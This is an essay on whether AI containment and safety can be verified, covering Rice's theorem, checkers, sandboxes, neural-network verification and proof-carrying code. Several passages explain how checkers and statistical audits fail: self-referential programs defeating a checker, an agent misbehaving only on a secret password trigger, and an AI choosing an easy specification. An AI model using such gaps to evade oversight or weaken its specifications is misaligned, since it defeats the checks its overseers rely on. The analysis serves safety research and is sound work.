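5. If the system can rewrite itself, no method decides in general whether its next version will still be safe.
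6. Therefore, no method can certify that a generally intelligent system is safe and will remain so.

The argument has a gap between line 1, which concerns how many computations one system can carry out, and line 3, which concerns how many systems a checker has to judge. For example, an interpreter that runs any program it receives and puts a 0 in front of the output can carry out every computation, yet it never returns a text that begins with 1. By Rice's theorem, no checker can decide this property for all programs, but it can be proved for this interpreter in one line.

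Alfonseca and colleagues leave a similar gap. They assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that its programming language includes a harmful command, and they conclude that nobody can compute whether to contain it. But a program can simulate a harmful command without carrying it out. Their proof requires a program that does harm once the simulation ends, and a system that can simulate any program doesn't have to work that way.

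Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed system on one fixed finite computer can be checked by exhaustive search, although the search may take far too long. Much of the argument therefore depends on line 5. The formal version considers a rule that turns the text of any program into the text of its next version. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no method can decide, for every program, whether applying the rule leaves the program's safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to that property.

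Lasting certification is possible for some systems that never stop changing what they compute, contrary to Gumbau Mezquita's inference that a system must first stop changing. Call a program good if it returns an even number on every input. Suppose the rule for producing the next version adds 2 to all of a program's results if its results on inputs 0 and 1 are equal, and otherwise adds 1. The rule spoils some good programs, such as the one that returns 0 on input 0 and 2 on every other input, so the theorem applies. But a system that starts by returning 0 on every input will next return 2 on every input, then 4, then 6, and a short proof shows that every version is good. The theorem rules out a general method that works for all starting programs, but it is sometimes still possible to prove that a particular one stays good.

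### Whether the checker must judge every program

An online discussion, *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, contains both sides of this dispute. The opening post criticises thought experiments in which one agent reads another's source code to learn how it makes decisions. The post argues that, by Rice's theorem, no agent can do this reliably for arbitrary opponents, or even for a clone of itself. A reply points out that the theorem doesn't prevent proofs about specific programs. For example, a program that only returns 0 obviously halts. Another participant objects that the post's reasoning "proves too much", since it would imply that nobody can prove any property of any program.

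This objection works against the inference from Rice's theorem to a particular program, but not against the theorem itself. The post is right about an agent that must judge whatever code a stranger submits, though even that agent can recognise an exact clone by comparing texts, as the copy-only program in the last section does. Engineers who want a safe system are in a better position because they choose which program to build. They can discard every design they haven't proved safe, so they need a proof only for the one they keep.

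For the same reason, the checker doesn't always have to answer. Gumbau Mezquita requires a verifier to be infallible, complete and fast. If it is only infallible, it may reject a safe program, and the engineers then have to rewrite the program or find a better proof. That takes time and may reduce performance, but it doesn't make anyone less safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that it is practical to be so selective. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. Without these features, they write, it could not help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right that proofs about such a system would be extremely hard to find, but undecidability doesn't support this claim,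 which is about the difficulty of one engineering task. Although some programs in a general-purpose language can't be verified, people can still choose to write ones that can.

The theorems also assume no time limit, since they concern whether a program will *ever* do harm. As the first section explained, it is decidable whether a program does harm within a fixed time, or whether it ever does harm on a computer with fixed memory and no outside input, though the answer may take too long to compute. This holds no matter how often the computer rewrites its own software. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant only if the guarantee must cover computers of every size, for example because the system may keep acquiring hardware.

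### Whether harm is a property of behaviour

Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, which are determined by the outputs a program gives for its inputs. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that many properties people care about are not semantic. For example, a program might write a classified text into its memory, erase it and then return something harmless. Another program could return the same outputs without ever writing the text, so whether a program exposes the text to someone watching its memory is not a semantic property.

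Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that people may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox replies that intelligence also depends on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, however impressive its answers. So two programs with the same outputs can differ in intelligence, which means Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox concludes that it remains open whether containment and intelligence are decidable.

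A precise definition of containment would usually settle the question, because the main proof by Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't rely on Rice's theorem. Suppose a contained program must never write a certain classified text to memory or output. Take a program that runs T on I, using a code in which that text can't appear, and then writes the text. This program breaks the rule exactly when T halts on I. Whether a program obeys the rule is therefore undecidable, even though this isn't a semantic property. Nobody has yet defined intelligence precisely enough for a proof either way.

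Harm is also hard to define. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the forbidden operation in the theorems is a specified event and not a model of harm. Without an exact definition of harm, the impossibility theorems don't apply to it, but nobody can prove a program harmless either. Engineers can still prove narrower claims, such as that a program never sends a certain command to a machine, and then argue in ordinary language that this prevents a particular harm.

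### Systems that nobody chose in advance

The reply that engineers need to verify only one program assumes they know which program they will run. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, agrees that people can fully verify a simple fixed program, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe, from its source code. But he argues that research should focus on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that could control such a system would also work for easier ones, and because advances in technology will eventually force people to face that case.

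However, the worst system that people might build is not the worst program that could exist. People might design even a self-improving system so that proofs about it are possible, as with the Gödel machine. Löb's theorem limits what such a machine can prove about itself, but not what people can prove about it in a stronger theory.

Engineers choose a neural network's structure and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. The resulting program comes with no proof of safety. Undecidability is still not the obstacle, because a network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, and any precise yes-or-no question about a finite family of networks is decidable. After training, engineers need the answer for only one setting, but they lack a practical way to find it and a precise definition of harm.

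The assumption of arbitrary programs is more realistic when somebody else chooses the code. In Nayebi's case, an attacker may replace the original agent with any program. Nayebi lists three responses: restrict agents to a class for which safety is decidable, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi prefers the last two because he considers it unlikely that people would restrict agents in this way. Proposition 4 allows the restriction, so this preference rests on a forecast about people's choices.

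Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper faces a similar situation every day, because it checks programs that an AI assistant writes in a general-purpose language. It controls only which programs are accepted, not which are submitted. It doesn't need to recognise every safe program, as long as it rejects every unsafe one and recognises enough safe ones for the assistant to finish its work.

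## Agents built so that they can be checked

A checker that may reject safe programs is useful only if it still accepts enough of them, and designers can help by writing programs that are easy to check. The modal agents that play the prisoner's dilemma are one example, since a program can compute the outcome of any match between them. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, says that the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues does not rule out practical work on the foundations of safety. How much that work can guarantee depends on how designers restrict their programs.

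### Programs that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. They assume that people have already written a *judge*, a program that reads an input and the system's output and decides whether the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned. Melo and colleagues argue that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable, as they had in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024).

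Knowing that an agent always halts is not enough to decide whether it is aligned. The construction is the one the first section used for programs that return only even numbers. Given any program M, we can build an agent that runs M for n steps on input n, then returns an output the judge rejects if M has halted and one the judge accepts if it has not. This agent always halts, but it is aligned exactly when M never halts. A checker that tests it on 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find any violation, but it can't confirm that there are none, because there are always more inputs to try.

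The main example of Melo and colleagues, a neural network with a fixed number of layers, adds the missing condition. It always stops, and it also reads inputs of a fixed length. If that length is L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a checker can run the network and the judge on all of them. Alignment is then decidable, but the check would take far too long. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 6,272 bits, so there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ such images.

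The guarantee may not hold when an agent calls a language model in a loop, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. This meets both conditions, since an agent that takes at most 1,000 steps can read only limited input. The check does not work for the program above because its running time grows with n.

They also suggest giving the agent a utility function with a growing penalty for time, so that stopping eventually becomes better than continuing. This is weaker than a counter because it makes the agent stop only if it really maximises that function. Melo and colleagues set out to determine whether a system pursues the goal its designers specified, so this method presupposes what they wanted to check.

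Gumbau Mezquita replies that their restriction makes only one finite configuration decidable at a time, but a self-modifying system may move to another. A counter outside the system's control would still apply after such a change, as long as the system cannot start copies of itself that run without a counter.

### Judging each output

Melo and colleagues also describe a design that needs no exhaustive check. The system runs the judge on each output before releasing it, and if the judge rejects the output, the system releases a substitute that the judge accepts. If the model and the judge always halt, and an acceptable substitute is available for every input, the combined system is aligned on every input, even if there are infinitely many. The proof takes one line and doesn't depend on what the model outputs. The filter would even make the program built from M aligned, without anyone having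 to find out whether M halts.

This guarantee depends on how good the judge is. Suppose an agent may spend $100 in total, but the judge checks each purchase separately. The judge will approve ten $50 purchases, because none exceeds the limit on its own. To enforce the limit, it must check the whole purchase history. Melo and colleagues accept that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. They also point out that the same kind of wrapper could make any halting program misaligned.

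### Time limits and finite memory

Whether a program opens the safe becomes decidable if the program has a fixed time limit of T steps, because a checker can run it for T steps. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, enforces such a limit by requiring the sender of each transaction to pay for its computation in advance. Pérez-Acle asks whether a checker could answer faster by reading the code.

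No checker can do so for every program, by the first section's argument about halting within t steps. A program d can run the checker on d's own text and open the safe only if the checker approves. A checker that is always right must therefore run for T steps on d, up to a constant factor, on any machine that can simulate programs efficiently.

In the worst case, reliably checking a program before running it takes about as long as running it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation. A checker that is always faster must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

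Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against the program designed to defeat it, with step limits T from 8 to 1,024. The checker that ran the program for all T steps was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. One of them monitored its program for T/2 steps and approved it, but the program opened the safe at step T/2 + 3. Another found the forbidden operation in its program's code and rejected the program, which then did nothing. A gatekeeper can tolerate many mistakes of this second kind because they are harmless.

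Finite memory also makes the question decidable. A program that receives no outside input and uses at most m bits of memory, including its place in the code, either stops or begins to repeat itself within 2^m steps. For m = 100, running that many steps would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second.

Pérez-Acle writes that the self-referential program forces a checker to take about 2^m steps here too, but the proof doesn't establish this for programs with m bits of memory. The self-referential program has to run the checker, which may need more than m bits, so it may fall outside the class of programs the checker has to handle. The proof shows that an always-correct checker needs at least as much memory as the programs it checks, apart from a constant. Gumbau Mezquita writes that checking a fixed finite system is PSPACE-hard, so a fast general method would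 also give a fast way to solve every problem that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the program runs. Most computer scientists think no such method can exist.

A short proof can show that a machine with a huge number of states never performs a forbidden operation, for example when its program contains no instruction for that operation. Melo and colleagues worry that each computer needs a larger one to check it, which needs a still larger one, without end, but this follows only if people check by exhaustive search.

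### How often random programs cause trouble

The programs in these proofs are designed to defeat a checker. Pérez-Acle studied how ordinary programs behave by generating 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and the table shows how many of those a trial run of limited length missed.

| Steps in the trial run | Unsafe programs missed |
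|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% of those with 24 instructions, none of those with 4 |
| 16 | 2.9% of those with 24 instructions |
| 32 | 0.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 64 | two programs in total |
| 128 or more | none |

At every program length, the median unsafe program opened the safe within six steps. The slowest took 123 steps. Longer programs tended to take longer, so no fixed number of trial steps is enough for programs of every size.

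The results may be too favourable, because the error counts exclude programs whose long-run behaviour the analysis couldn't settle, and late violations are most likely among those programs. Random instructions also don't resemble what a competent programmer or an attacker would write, and either could easily write a program that acts late. The program that opens the safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture passed a trial of a million steps. Pérez-Acle also tried a program that looks for a counterexample to the false claim that every square is below one million, and the trial caught it at step 1,001.

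Longer trials did not reduce wrongful rejections under the confidentiality rule, which requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it reads. A trial of 1,024 steps wrongly rejected 5,433 programs, and one of 4,096 steps wrongly rejected 5,434. All of these programs publish the same endless report for both memos, but at different speeds. They comply because the rule does not restrict timing, but the trial rejects them because one report is longer than the other whenever the trial stops.

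### Sampling an agent that uses chance

If an agent or its environment involves chance, a single run doesn't show everything the agent might do, even within a fixed number of steps. Nayebi proposes running the agent repeatedly for a limited number of steps, H. According to Proposition 5 in the November 2025 version of the paper, this gives an efficient randomised test for safety, where an agent is safe if the probability that it violates corrigibility within H steps is exactly zero.

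The test in the proof estimates this probability from many runs and outputs "safe" if the estimate is below 1/4. This doesn't decide the stated property, because an agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs will almost always pass if the number of runs is large. The proof also guarantees only that the estimate is probably within 1/2 of the true value, so even a perfectly safe agent could fail. More runs would fix the second problem but not the first.

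A different test is unlikely to help. Suppose an agent tosses 100 coins to set the 100 true-or-false variables in a logical formula, and misbehaves if the formula comes out true. The probability of misbehaviour is exactly zero only if no choice of values makes the formula true. If exactly one choice does, the probability is 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), and no feasible number of runs would reveal it.

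An efficient test for "exactly zero" would therefore show whether any formula can come out true. That would give an efficient method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. In technical terms, the exact question is *coNP-hard*. The proposition does hold if neither the agent nor its environment uses chance, since a single run of H steps then gives the answer.

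Nayebi adds that the audit can keep the agent's weights secret from the verifier. In the proof, however, the company being audited sends no messages and the verifier runs the agent itself, which requires having the agent.

Sampling an agent's runs gives a useful statistical guarantee. If an agent misbehaved in 0.1% of runs, the chance of 3,000 independent runs without a violation would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 clean runs put the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, however large or complex the agent is. But at a rate just under 0.1%, an agent that runs a million times a day would still commit almost 1,000 violations a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, with the same confidence, takes about 3 million clean runs.

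The guarantee covers only situations that arise in the same way as those in the tests. An agent that misbehaves only when its input contains a certain 64-bit password will pass any realistic number of random tests, but an attacker who knows the password can trigger the misbehaviour at will. Good behaviour over H steps also gives no assurance about step H + 1.

### Fixed neural networks

Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that language models with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision cannot perform the arbitrary computation that Rice's theorem requires. Precise questions about such a model's outputs are decidable, but can be very hard to answer.

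The difficulty already appears in simple networks. Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which add a constant to a weighted sum of their inputs and output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If x and y are each 0 or 1, the unit max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − x turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. These two operations, "and" and "not", are enough to build any logical formula. Deciding whether some input leads to a forbidden output can therefore be as hard as deciding whether some choice of values makes a formula true. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it belongs to NP and is as hard as any problem there, even when the inputs can be any numbers in a bounded range.

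*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses a similar construction for a system that reads m bits. One bad input gives such a system an error rate of 2^(−m), so checking that the rate is below any smaller limit means checking that there are no bad inputs, which is coNP-complete. The construction doesn't support Yao's extension of this conclusion to practical limits such as one error in a million. When m is 20, one bad input gives an error rate of about one in a million, but a computer can try all 1,048,576 inputs. When m is 100, the result concerns error rates below about 10^(−30), which is far stricter than any practical limit.

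These results describe the worst case, and existing tools can verify some networks. A ReLU network is a linear function once we fix which units are positive and which output 0. Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou search through the possible combinations of positive and zero units, skipping those they can rule out. With k undetermined units there may be 2^k combinations, so the search can take exponential time.

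*Bound propagation* is faster and less precise. It calculates the range of values each unit can take from the ranges of the units before it. Suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 1 and adds the outputs of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, 1 − x). The sum is always 1, but each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so bound propagation shows only that the sum is between 0 and 2. It can't confirm that the output stays at or below 1.5. If the checker splits the input range at 0.5 and bounds each half separately, the upper bound is 1.5 in both halves, and the network passes. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

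Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks with 300 ReLU units each, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. In 2022 the annual competition for neural network verification tools included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the properties to verify concerned only small changes to particular images. Large language models have over a thousand times as many parameters. It is also harder to specify what to verify in them, because nobody has a formula for "the answer helps nobody to build a weapon" that is as precise as the one for "the label stays the same if these pixels change slightly".

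Agarwal argues that no checker can be sound, approve every aligned system and always be fast, for two independent reasons. One is the computational hardness described above. The other is that a fast checker can try only a limited number of inputs. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 if its input is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no input in that range can't tell them apart.

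This limits an auditor who can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. But a checker that can read the system's parameters only has to compare θ with 0.05. Reluplex, Marabou and the bound-propagation tools all read the parameters, so the second barrier doesn't apply to them.

### Checkers that reject some safe programs

Pérez-Acle's Theorem 4 describes what a gatekeeper can achieve if it doesn't have to approve every safe program. A program is *needed* if the gatekeeper must approve it. There is a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision, approves every needed program and rejects every unsafe one if and only if some decidable set contains all the needed programs and no unsafe ones. It doesn't matter which other safe programs the set contains. If the gatekeeper is allowed never to decide on some programs, a semi-decidable set is enough.

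For instance, if people need only programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise these from their text. The theorem is easy to prove, since the gatekeeper's own list of approved programs is such a set. It is useful because it replaces a question about all programs with one about the programs people need.

In Pérez-Acle's experiments, how often sound methods succeeded depended on the rule and on how crude the method was. One experiment covered all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language. For the rule about the safe, sound methods reached a verdict on 98.2% of these programs and were never wrong. For confidentiality, they reached a verdict on only 42.6% of the programs whose status was known. Another experiment covered every possible machine with three, four or five states. A gatekeeper that approved only machines without the forbidden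 operation accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

Linux relies on a checker of this type. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error could crash the whole computer. Before a program runs, a verifier follows its possible paths and tracks the range of values each variable can have. It rejects the program unless it can show, by examining at most a million instructions, that every memory access is within bounds and that the program ends. If the verifier rejects a safe program, the programmer has to rewrite it in a form that the verifier can check.

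A verifier with a sound design can still fail if it is implemented incorrectly. In 2020, a security researcher gained full control of a Linux system by exploiting an error in how the eBPF verifier calculated ranges.

### Programs that arrive with proofs

The eBPF verifier has to find its own argument for a program's safety. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee described *proof-carrying code*, in which the program's author supplies the argument:

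1. The gatekeeper publishes a safety rule, such as "never write outside your own block of memory".
2. From the program's text, the gatekeeper calculates a formula which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the rule.
3. The author supplies a proof of the formula.
4. The gatekeeper checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

Suppose a program has a list with k places, checks that n is at most k, and then fills places 0 to n − 1 one at a time. The author adds a note that the counter i is between 0 and n at the start of every round, and proves that each round keeps this true. The program writes to place i only when i is below n, so it always stays within the list. The gatekeeper might not have found the note on its own, but it can easily check it.

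The gatekeeper doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the program and the proof, even if both came from an AI system. An invalid proof fails the check, and if somebody changes the program, the gatekeeper calculates a new formula that the old proof has to match. Checking always stops, so the gatekeeper never has to answer an undecidable question. It will still reject safe programs that have no proof in its theory, such as the self-referential program in the previous section. Amin's proposal applies the same method repeatedly to self-modifying programs, which must supply a proof with every change to their code.

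Even with a time limit of T steps, some programs that obey the rule may have no short proof that they do. Pérez-Acle notes that if every case of compliance and every violation had a short, quickly checkable certificate, every problem solvable in exponential time would belong to NP. Whether they all do is an open question in complexity theory.

The main practical drawback has been the work of writing proofs. In 2009 the team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, reported that the proof took about 20 person-years and ran to about 200,000 lines, for 8,700 lines of C code. AI may greatly reduce this work, since it can already help produce very long formal proofs, such as the one described in the first section.

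Success in proving mathematical conjectures is weaker evidence that AI systems can prove software correct, because a famous conjecture usually comes with a precise statement. For most programs, somebody first has to write down what the program should do. If an AI system writes this specification, it may choose one that is easy to meet and leaves out something important. A proof checker would accept a proof that the program meets this specification, as it accepted the misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. People therefore have to examine the specification, even if they never read the proof.

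### Proofs about the world

Some researchers want to apply formal proofs to AI systems that act in the physical world. Melo and colleagues cite Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable general AI. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of such proposals, which they called *guaranteed safe AI*. Each proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes in that model are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in the model.

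The AI system may be a neural network that nobody understands. In one version, it proposes a plan or a control program together with a proof, and the verifier checks the proof before anyone carries out the proposal. This is proof-carrying code with a much more ambitious safety rule. The guarantee covers only the proposal, so nobody has to decide what an arbitrary neural network will do.

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that such proofs are about a model, not the world. No existing model of the human body or of a society is accurate enough to prove that an action will harm nobody. The same problem applies to the Gödel machine's axioms about its environment, since a valid proof from a false axiom does not guarantee that its conclusion is true.

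The objection is strong against a promise that an AI system will never cause harm, but much weaker against narrow claims about machines that people designed. Engineers know almost exactly how a processor carries out instructions, so a proof that a program never sends data to the network is nearly as reliable as the hardware. They also have good models of some physical systems, such as aircraft under normal conditions, but a proof has to allow for the models' known margins of error.

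Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to include uncertainty. The verifier might then prove that an unacceptable outcome has a probability below one in a million, rather than that it can't happen. That bound depends on the probabilities in the model, which people have to estimate from observations. They have few observations of rare disasters, and they can't run millions of trials, as they could with a program in a sandbox, when a single failure could be catastrophic.
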